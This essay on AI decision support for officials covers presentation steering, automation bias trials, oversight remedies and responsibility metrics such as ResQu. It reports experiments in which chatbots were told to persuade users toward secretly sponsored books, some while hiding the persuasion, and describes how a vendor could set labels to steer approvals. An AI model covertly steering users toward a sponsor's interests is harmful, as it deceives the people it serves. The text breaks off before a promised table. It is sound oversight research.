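An official who reads two sentences about a forty-page application depends on the person or system that chose those sentences. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how much a language model can influence a choice in this way. In two preregistered experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

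| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

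The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero.

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most useful for decision support. Both chatbots put the sponsored books first, but only the second was instructed to persuade people to choose them. That instruction more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Wording therefore mattered far more than position, although a chatbot can also respond to what each reader says, which a fixed summary cannot. The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose.

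It is unclear how much of this carries over to officials. The participants had little at stake, and roughly two-thirds gave up the book they had just picked when Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar instead. An official has criteria to apply and can read the application itself. The chatbots also had explicit instructions to persuade, which a grant agency would have no reason to give. But a summary can favour one project without such instructions, for instance by mentioning one team's prizes and another team's delays.

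### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that steering doesn't require a human weakness such as skimming or sensitivity to wording, though the effects so far seem to depend on one. In the paper's example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. A judge wants correct verdicts and convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides what kind of investigation to run and must report the result truthfully.

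Suppose 30 of 100 defendants are guilty. Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If an investigation reveals the whole truth, she convicts the 30 guilty ones. The prosecutor can get more convictions with a test that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Anyone it flags is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. She acquits the other 40, who are certainly innocent.

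The judge knows all of this, including that the prosecutor picked the test to maximise convictions, but she still convicts and isn't making a mistake. At exactly 50% she has no reason to prefer either verdict, and if the test flagged one fewer innocent person, convicting would be the better choice.

The prosecutor can get at most 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 are. A judge who insisted on 90% certainty would convict at most 33, so a demanding standard protects her even when the prosecutor controls the evidence.

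If wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals are equally bad, the test benefits only the prosecutor. The judge would be right in 70 cases out of 100 if she acquitted everyone. With the test she is also right in 70, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones.

A vendor can influence decisions through the way its software turns scores into labels. Suppose the vendor wants officials to approve more projects, and its system shows "high confidence" instead of the estimated chance of success. The vendor can set the cut-off so that the label covers all the strong projects and as many weak ones as possible, while keeping the average success rate just high enough to justify approval. An official who knows only the label and its average success rate is right to approve every project that has it. If the system showed the score, the official could tell the strong projects from the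 weak ones.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, a prosecutor must choose the test in advance and can't suppress a result he dislikes. Lawyers may find it hard to commit to that, but a vendor does something close to it whenever it fixes a cut-off before the cases arrive.

The prosecutor also needs to know a lot about the judge and the defendants. If his test flags one innocent person too many, fewer than half of the 61 people flagged are guilty, and the judge acquits them all. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, studies a prosecutor who doesn't know how common guilt is and must choose a test that works without that knowledge. Robertson finds that a prosecutor can gain even when the judge hates wrongful convictions far more than she values just verdicts, as long as he doesn't underestimate that hatred. A log of an official's past approvals would help a vendor here too.

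### Helpful ordering and steering

One objection to calling any of this steering is that some choice of presentation is unavoidable. As Ganguli, Feenberg and colleagues write in *It's good to be first*, a list has "by necessity some ordering of options". A summary has to leave things out, and a probability has to be worded somehow. If every presentation influences the choice, a complaint about influence applies to all of them, including an alphabetical list of names on paper.

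The objection shows that some influence is inevitable, but the agency still has to choose which. It could shuffle the list, which is one of the remedies in VoxEU's summary of the NBER study. If the software draws a new order for each official, no project gains an advantage across many readers. Each official will still tend to favour whatever comes first, though, and shuffling also removes useful help, because someone with time to read only three applications properly would want the three strongest at the top.

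Disclosure does less than one might expect to separate help of that kind from steering. The judge had complete disclosure, and it did not help her at all. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications and found that telling people about a nudge did not weaken its effect on their behaviour. Overall, disclosure strengthened the effect, though not in the few studies that also included a group without any nudge. Most of this evidence concerns defaults in online or laboratory experiments. A default works partly as advice, and explaining why someone set it may make that advice clearer.

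Disclosure worked better in the search experiment, where the most effective labels told people which way each result leaned. An official who reads "this list favours teams that have won grants before" has some reason to look further down the list, while "AI ranked this list" gives them nothing to act on.

The effort it takes the official to choose another option also matters, and it is simple to check. Approving the top project might take one click, while choosing the seventh requires a written justification and a supervisor's signature. Some extra effort may be reasonable if departures from the ranking are often mistakes, but officials will then rarely depart from it for the sake of a small improvement. Equal effort doesn't guarantee a free choice, since the readers in Salvi and colleagues' experiment could pick any book they liked.

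That leaves the question of whose objective the ranking serves, which I think of as the test the other two can't replace.

If the prosecutor had wanted correct verdicts, he would have chosen the investigation that revealed everything. The judge would have had the same powers and the same knowledge of the procedure, but she would have been right in all 100 cases instead of 70. A ranking by likelihood of finishing on time helps the official if the agency wants timely completion from its grants, but it steers the official if the vendor chose that measure because it favours another customer.

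Asking officials afterwards whether they are satisfied with their choices would not reliably reveal the difference. Salvi and colleagues told participants which books were sponsored, then let them reconsider taking the dollar. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by only about five percentage points, even though sponsorship was assigned at random and served no reader's interests.

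Some objectives are also hard to classify. A developer may measure success by how often officials accept the top recommendation, without wanting to steer anyone. Software tuned to that measure will get better at winning approval, either because it finds better projects or because it describes them more persuasively. *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) studies the second possibility, adding framing to the prosecutor's problem and using language models to search for the wording that works best. An agency could find out which is happening by having some officials judge the same projects from the full applications, without the summaries or the ranking.

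## Why people accept recommendations and what makes them check

An official who approves the top project on every list may have stopped checking, or may lack the time or information to check. She may fear the consequences of refusing, or she may have good reason to trust the software. The approvals look the same in the agency's log whatever the cause, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

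In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) borrow a list of four things a person needs to oversee an AI system: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to intervene, control over their own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A right to refuse does not always give a person the power to intervene, and it gives them none of the other three.

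### Four causes of acceptance

Automation bias means accepting a system's output when available evidence shows it to be wrong, or missing a problem because the system didn't flag it. At the grant office, an official would make the first error if she approved a recommended project whose file says that the team has disbanded, and the second if she overlooked an ineligible applicant because no warning appeared. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey that traces the bias to limited attention: people skip their own check, especially when they have a lot on their minds. The official can refuse a recommendation, but if she skips the check, she won't find a reason to.

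Better software may make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

Lack of time has a similar effect on people who are fully alert. In the workshops that Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Someone with that workload has to accept most of the AI's grades without reading the answers.

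More time doesn't help an official who has no independent information. If she sees only a score and a two-sentence summary, she can't find a mistake in either, and she would be guessing if she rejected the recommendation. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as an output gets harder to verify.

The last cause is how the institution assigns blame. An official who approves a project that fails can point to its score, but one who passes over the top-scoring project for one that fails has to explain herself. Suppose she faces a penalty of *K* for a wrong override and *c* for a wrong approval. To protect herself, she should override only if she thinks the chance that the recommendation is wrong exceeds *K*/(*K* + *c*). If the penalties are equal, this threshold is 50%. If the penalty for a wrong override is nine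 times as large, the threshold is 90%, and she will approve a project that she thinks is 85% likely to be the wrong choice. Her right to refuse then does little for the applicants, even though she may have read every page and reached her own view.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about armies, whose standing procedures might require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues would blame the resulting errors on senior officers' decisions rather than the operator's bias, and they suggest studying the problem with teams in a laboratory. The experiments below provide little evidence about this cause because they mostly test individuals who have no manager to answer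 to.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The largest of these experiments is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, most saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, which the researchers described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

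Participants changed their answers in 23% of rounds. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI trust it too much. But changing an answer isn't always a sign of bias, since about half the recommendations were right. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than guessing between two options, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system described as extensively tested.

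Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 of the earlier participants of similar age and education. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. After adjusting for practice scores and AI background, they estimated that the earlier participants had an 18.2% chance of following wrong advice, compared with 8.3% for the cadets. Training may explain the gap, but cadets differ from other young people in many other ways, and they did the task three years later.

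Professionals can do much worse than the cadets. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the share for very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%. This is automation bias in the strict sense, because the radiologists could see the images themselves. However, the suggestions didn't come from a real product, and 12 errors in 40 is more than a hospital would hope for.

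More recent trials use real language models, although newer ones have since replaced them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the rest, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The training didn't remove the problem, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it reduced it.

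In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested a system that cites its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw the system's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the advice, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

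In 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and the system gave a wrong one. Physicians gave up their correct answer in 17 of these cases. When they thought a citation supported the system, they kept their answer in 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they saw no such support. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that appeared well supported may have been harder to spot.

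Time pressure had a less obvious effect in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where medical experts made 560 AI-assisted estimates of the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. The advice moved them from the wrong side of a 25% threshold to the right side 29 times, and from the right side to the wrong side 38 times. Changes to the wrong side occurred in about 7% of estimates with or without time pressure, but the estimates were further from the truth under pressure. These are raw comparisons from a reduced sample. The experts also had time to look at the sample, which not every reviewer has.

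People may be less likely to accept recommendations uncritically outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could not reliably tell which clinical notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it could also mean that the doctors paid the chatbot little attention.

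### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that they should take. Algorithm aversion means preferring one's own judgement to an algorithm's despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight. Chanda and colleagues found that the same physicians rejected 36% of the correct advice they received when their own answer was wrong and accepted 35% of the wrong advice when their own answer was right.

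Kahn and colleagues report a higher figure for aversion than for bias, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. But the number of trials they counted almost equals the number of easy rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the 45% includes people who already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change. The figure is therefore weak evidence of aversion. Kahn and colleagues also say that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

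Public officials often depart from risk scores too. Kentucky made risk assessments compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), Megan Stevenson found that judges changed their decisions at first and then drifted back towards their old habits. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with information from the call, whereas the grant official has nothing to compare with her two-sentence summary.

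So a high override rate can come from habit or from good checking. A mistaken override can be disastrous. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after, according to Kahn and colleagues, rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system.

### When following the system is right

Deference is justified when a person has good grounds to think that the system is more likely to be right than she is, and nothing about the case suggests an exception. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a project will finish on time. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time and the official 70%, both answers are equally common, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, the results would be:

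| | Official right | Official wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 63 | 27 |
| Software wrong | 7 | 3 |

The official and the software disagree in 34 cases, and the software is right in 27 of them. Unless the official can tell which seven she got right, she does best by following the software every time, which makes her right in 90 cases. Overriding it in a random half of the disagreements would make her right in only 80.

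Results like this are common. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 review of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses on decision tasks and gains on creative ones. Adding a human tended to reduce performance where the AI was the stronger partner and to improve it where the AI was not. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports on a separate analysis of 52 health care studies by Liu and colleagues, which found that AI usually helped clinicians, but that the two together did better than either alone less often than expected.

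*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 diagnostic trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the group without it. For *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and discussed the differences. In their trial, doctors scored 75% without AI and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether the doctor or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87% in the paper's results section and 90% in its abstract. Better design closed most of the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone, but the doctors' input still did not measurably improve on the AI's score.

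The gap between doctors and software has since grown much larger on some tests. In Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a system called MAI-DxO worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. It got 83% of very hard cases right, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. If their mistakes on the hard cases were unrelated, the software would be right and the physician wrong about nine times as often as the reverse.

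These figures don't settle whether a hospital doctor should defer to the software. Park's report for the Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) cites TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases, whereas Microsoft tested generalists. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Still, a generalist facing such a case would need a specific reason to overrule the software.

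Justified deference moves the effective decision to the software as much as bias does. The official who follows the 90% system in all 34 disagreements is behaving sensibly, but her view of the projects affects none of the 100 outcomes. She has decided only to rely on the software for this kind of case, and she may not have decided even that if the agency bought the system and told her to use it. Unlike a biased official, she can defend her approvals, but her defence is the software's track record and would be the same for every project.

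The official is also justified in deferring to the software only about completion dates, which are all its record covers. That record doesn't show whether a safe project is worth more than a risky one that might matter more, and it may not hold for new kinds of applicants. If she keeps those questions for herself, she still has something to decide, provided that the ranking doesn't already have answers to them built in.

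### What the remedies achieve

One common proposal is to make people record their own judgement before they see the software's. Everett and colleagues tested this with 70 American doctors. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other wrote down their own assessment first. Recording first did not improve the results. Doctors who did so scored 82% overall, not significantly different from the 85% scored by those who saw the AI first, and the AI-first group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Recording first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions. The time difference was statistically significant only after that exclusion.

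The trial did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it can't show whether recording an answer first protects people from it. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians recorded their answers first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct ones. Recording leaves evidence of what the person would have decided alone, but it can also bias the advice. Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI echoed the doctor's assessment, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An agency would do better to hide the official's view from the software until the software has answered.

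Prompts that interrupt people have stronger support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The physicians may have stopped to think, or they may just have deferred to the traffic light instead of ChatGPT.

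An older experiment isolates the effect of reflection better. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, tested designs that pushed people to think before accepting an AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a vendor that sells software on user satisfaction would have some reason to leave them out.

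Explanations often fail to stop people from accepting wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the harm. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnoses, even though the explanations contained errors. Longer reasoning from the model may not help either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, model suggestions helped physicians with less experience, but biased answers sharply reduced that benefit, and further step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

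An explanation is more useful if it gives people something to check. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the system was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the rest. An official could use that difference to decide which cases to examine further. But the same cue accounts for most of the correct answers that physicians abandoned, so a supporting citation is a reason to be more confident, but not to stop checking.

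Researchers planted errors in trials to measure whether people checked recommendations. Airport security uses the same idea to keep screeners alert: software inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The review that Kahn and colleagues cite gives some indirect support for this approach, since people made fewer automation-bias errors when a system's accuracy varied. A grant office could try this without making its system worse by adding a few fake recommendations and withdrawing them before paying out any money. But officials would spend time on applications that don't exist, and some might start to distrust good advice. Planted errors also wouldn't help officials who lack the information to spot them.

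Minimum review times have even less evidence behind them. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), which is about military decisions, Anna Rosalie Greipl thinks that time requirements and other restrictions may help but are unlikely to be enough, though she offers no measurements. In the tumour-cell study, removing time pressure made errors smaller but no less frequent. An official can also wait for the timer to run out without using the time to review the case. A ten-minute minimum would limit each official to 48 approvals in an eight-hour day. If the software produces 500 cases a day, the agency must hire ten more officials, let a queue build up or drop the rule.

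A second reviewer helps to the extent that the two reviewers make different mistakes. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues abandoned a correct answer in 35% of the cases where the system wrongly contradicted it. If two such physicians worked separately and their lapses were unrelated, both would abandon the correct answer in about one in eight such cases. If both read the same misleading citation, the figure could stay close to 35%. A second official who sees the same summary and score therefore adds much less than one who starts from the full application, though the agency then needs another full reading. The traffic light in the 2026 trial applied the same idea with less human work, by taking its ratings from three models of different families. But models can also share mistakes, and the trial did not compare them with a human second reviewer.

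Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases where its confidence is high and that clinicians handle the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. Clinicians would no longer spend time approving hundreds of recommendations they were never going to refuse. The hospital would have to accept openly that the software decides the cases it reads, and check by some other means that it is as accurate on them as its confidence implies.

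## Measuring how much of a decision was the human's

An agency that wants to know whether its officials still make the decisions usually looks first at the override rate, the share of cases in which an official departs from the system's recommendation. The rate is easy to calculate because the log already holds every recommendation and outcome, but it is hard to interpret because officials who work very differently can have the same rate. Suppose two grant officials each override the software in 1% of cases. The first defers to the software in nearly every case. The second reads each application in full before looking at the recommendation, and nearly always reaches the same answer.

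A high override rate is hard to interpret too, because people also override good advice out of habit. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the rates and collecting data on why people rejected outputs and how long they spent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests auditing a sample of the cases where officials agreed with the system, and making officials document their reasons for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Regulators have also started to ask for metrics, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority's July 2025 guidance requires ongoing monitoring through them, according to Digital Policy Alert. But metrics need a standard to compare them against, and *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) found that policies reject rubber-stamping without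 providing a way to tell whether a particular form of oversight is meaningful.

A judge can agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. A judge there decides whether to release arrested people without a deposit or require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores the risk that someone will miss court or commit a new crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised which cases came with the recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where it was visible and 69.9% of the cases where it was not, so most of the agreement would have happened anyway. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of algorithms in courts, reports research in which judges who received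 PSA recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but that figure alone does not show that the recommendations influenced them.

### The ResQu measure

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a score for the human's share of the outcome. It uses entropy, the same measure of uncertainty that gives the number of bits a shortlist removes. If an outcome *Z* can take several values *z*, each with probability *p*(*z*), its entropy is

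*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*).

When approvals and refusals are equally common, the entropy is 1 bit. When 90% of outcomes are approvals, it is only 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses "approved" will usually be right. Conditional entropy, *H*(*Z* | *Y*), is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who already knows *Y*. Douer and Meyer define the human's responsibility as

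Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | system variables) / *H*(*Z*).

The system variables are the information the software collected, its analysis and the action it chose. The score is 0 if these variables completely determine the outcome and 1 if knowing them doesn't help predict it. Between those values, the score is the fraction of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the variables are known, which Douer and Meyer attribute to the human.

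Suppose the software recommends approval half the time and an official follows it in 95% of cases, whichever way it points. Half of all outcomes are then approvals, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation still faces a 5% chance that the outcome differs from it, and the remaining uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits.

The official's score is 0.29. If she follows the software 99% of the time, it falls to 0.08. The score is well above the override rate in both cases because each rare event carries a lot of information.

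Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon that detects objects and must distinguish targets from harmless objects that resemble them. The operator and the machine each get an imperfect reading of every object. In the main calculations, a fifth of the objects are targets, both parties weigh mistakes in the same way, and the operator combines the two readings perfectly. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at identifying targets, the operator's score is below 20%. If it is more than three times as good, the score is close to zero. When the two are equally able, the score is roughly 40% to 60%, and it is higher when both are poor, because a poor machine adds little to what the operator can see.

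An operator can have the final say over every shot and still score low. The score can also be the same for a weapon that fires only when the operator authorises it and one that fires unless the operator stops it, because in the model the operator makes the same choice from the same information in both cases. That result assumes a perfectly rational operator. Defaults strongly affect ordinary people, so real operators might well let through shots that they would not have authorised.

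### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on students in Tel Aviv, 60 in one experiment and 30 in another. Participants played quality inspectors who accepted or rejected items based on the length of a rectangle. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed whether the software classified the item as defective. The researchers varied the accuracy of the light and the amount of overlap, which made the task easy for some participants and hard for others. Participants later rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale.

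| Participants | Software | Predicted score | Measured score | Felt (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Poor (second experiment) | Good, but with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation between the predicted and measured averages was 0.98, but a correlation can be that high even when the predictions are far from the measurements. In both experiments, poor inspectors working with good software contributed more than three times as much as the model predicted. The extra contribution made their decisions worse. They were less able to tell good items from bad than the light alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and follow the light.

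The software in the last row caught 99.6% of the defects but also flagged 65% of the intact items, because its designers had set it to avoid missed defects almost regardless of how many false alarms that caused. Participants had different priorities, so they were right to rely on it less, even though it was far better than they were at telling defective items from intact ones.

Participants' ratings of their own contribution followed their measured contribution quite closely, but their opinion of the software affected those ratings more than their actual contribution did. An agency that asks officials how much they contribute may partly be measuring how good they think the software is.

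*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) instead measures how much useful information each party's decisions contain. In one task, where the clues included whether a face flickered, the AI's predictions captured about 65% of the possible value and unaided humans' decisions captured about 15%. People who could see the AI's predictions reached only 30%. They kept a large share of the decision but missed more than half of the value the AI's predictions could have given them.

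### What raises and lowers the score

An official who overrides one recommendation in twenty at random gets the same score, 0.29, as one who overrides just as often but only when she has found a mistake. An official who decides every application by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum. The formula counts everything the software's outputs don't predict as the human's contribution, whether it comes from judgement or tiredness.

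A score of human contribution to AI-assisted writing has a similar weakness. It is based on the probability a language model assigns to the text, and *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (2026) concludes that such scores give too much credit for rare strings that anyone could copy in. In the same way, an agency that rewarded officials for a high responsibility score would give them a reason to override the system at random.

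The opposite problem affects the official who read every application and agreed 99 times in 100. If half the recommendations are approvals, she scores 0.08, the same as the colleague who read nothing. The Dane County trial shows how large this effect is in real decisions. When the judge never saw the recommendation, it had no influence, so the score should be 1, but the trial's published counts give 0.91. When the judge did see the recommendation, the score is 0.83. About half of the apparent loss of responsibility therefore arose because the judge and the tool were responding to some of the same facts, such as a person's criminal record.

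Douer and Meyer could reply that they set out to measure the human's *unique* contribution. By that definition, a low score for the expert is correct, because the outcomes would have been almost the same without her. But she acted on her own assessment of the reasons, which is one ordinary meaning of deciding, and the score doesn't measure that. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026) objects to percentage splits between humans and AI in mathematical research because the number has no stable meaning unless someone specifies what it measures, and the same caution applies here.

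A score that averages over many cases also gives little guidance about any one of them. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor reports that a milk container is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the container with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false because a faulty sensor reports a full container as empty. Flushing a full container costs about 5,040 shekels on average, and a needless trip to check costs 750. Even when the operator suspects that the container still holds milk, it is empty more than 99% of the time. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so scores 0.

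The researchers then told five employees a story in which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor in the story had filled the container half an hour earlier but was out of the room. The factory's own control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The real shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, because the operator could have called to ask, and the finance and quality managers gave similar ratings. The score of 0 supports the operator's general policy, but it doesn't show whether a phone call would have been worthwhile that morning.

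Averages can also hide changes over time. An official who read carefully in January and had stopped reading by June would get one score for the whole period. Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the score repeatedly when learning or fatigue may be changing people's behaviour.

### Judging a single past decision

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the human, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

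The information measure compares three sets of probabilities: those that follow from the system's output alone, those that follow from the person's own observations alone, and those that follow from combining both correctly. If *D* is the distance between two sets (Douer and Meyer use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1), the human's share is

*D*(combined, system) / [*D*(combined, system) + *D*(combined, human)].

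The share is large when the combined answer is close to what the person's own evidence suggested and far from what the system suggested.

Their worked example could describe a fraud alert. One case in five is fraud, and the system flags this one, which alone would put the chance of fraud at 72%. The employee has seen strong evidence against fraud, which alone would put the chance at 1%. Combining the evidence gives 8%. The employee supplied about 79% of the information, even though the system is generally the better detector.

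To judge the choice itself, Douer and Meyer assign values to the possible results: 10 for a correct answer of either kind, −10 for a false alarm and −20 for a missed case. Dismissing the alert then has an expected value of 7.6, and acting on it −8.4. The reasonableness of an action with expected value *U* is e^*U* divided by the same expression for the best action, so dismissing the alert scores 1 and acting on it almost 0. The alert in the example turned out to be genuine, but the employee still made the right choice with the evidence available. Such a choice goes wrong 8% of the time.

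These measures deal with several of the earlier problems. They can be applied to a single case. An expert whose evidence gives the same probabilities as the system's gets an information share of 50% rather than zero. A random override against strong evidence scores close to zero for reasonableness.

These measures are worse at showing what the person actually did. The information measure assumes that the human combined all the evidence perfectly, and investigators usually know only what was in the file. If they assume that the official read the file, an official who never opened it gets the same 79% as one who studied it for an hour.

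The reasonableness measure also depends on the units of the values. In one of Douer and Meyer's near-ties, the slightly worse action scores 78%. If an investigator multiplied all the values by ten, the same action would score less than 10%, although nothing about the choice would have changed. Investigators would need to agree on a scale before looking at the case.

### The counterfactual test

The two grant officials with 1% override rates differ in what they would have done if the software had recommended the opposite. In the counterfactual test, an auditor measures this difference directly by changing the recommendation, keeping the case the same and counting how many outcomes change.

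One person can't judge the same application twice without being influenced by the first judgment, so the auditor has to compare groups of cases. Suppose each official reviews 100 closed applications from another office. For a random 50, the auditor reverses the software's recommendation and leaves the rest of the file unchanged. The table shows how often each official reached the answer the software originally gave.

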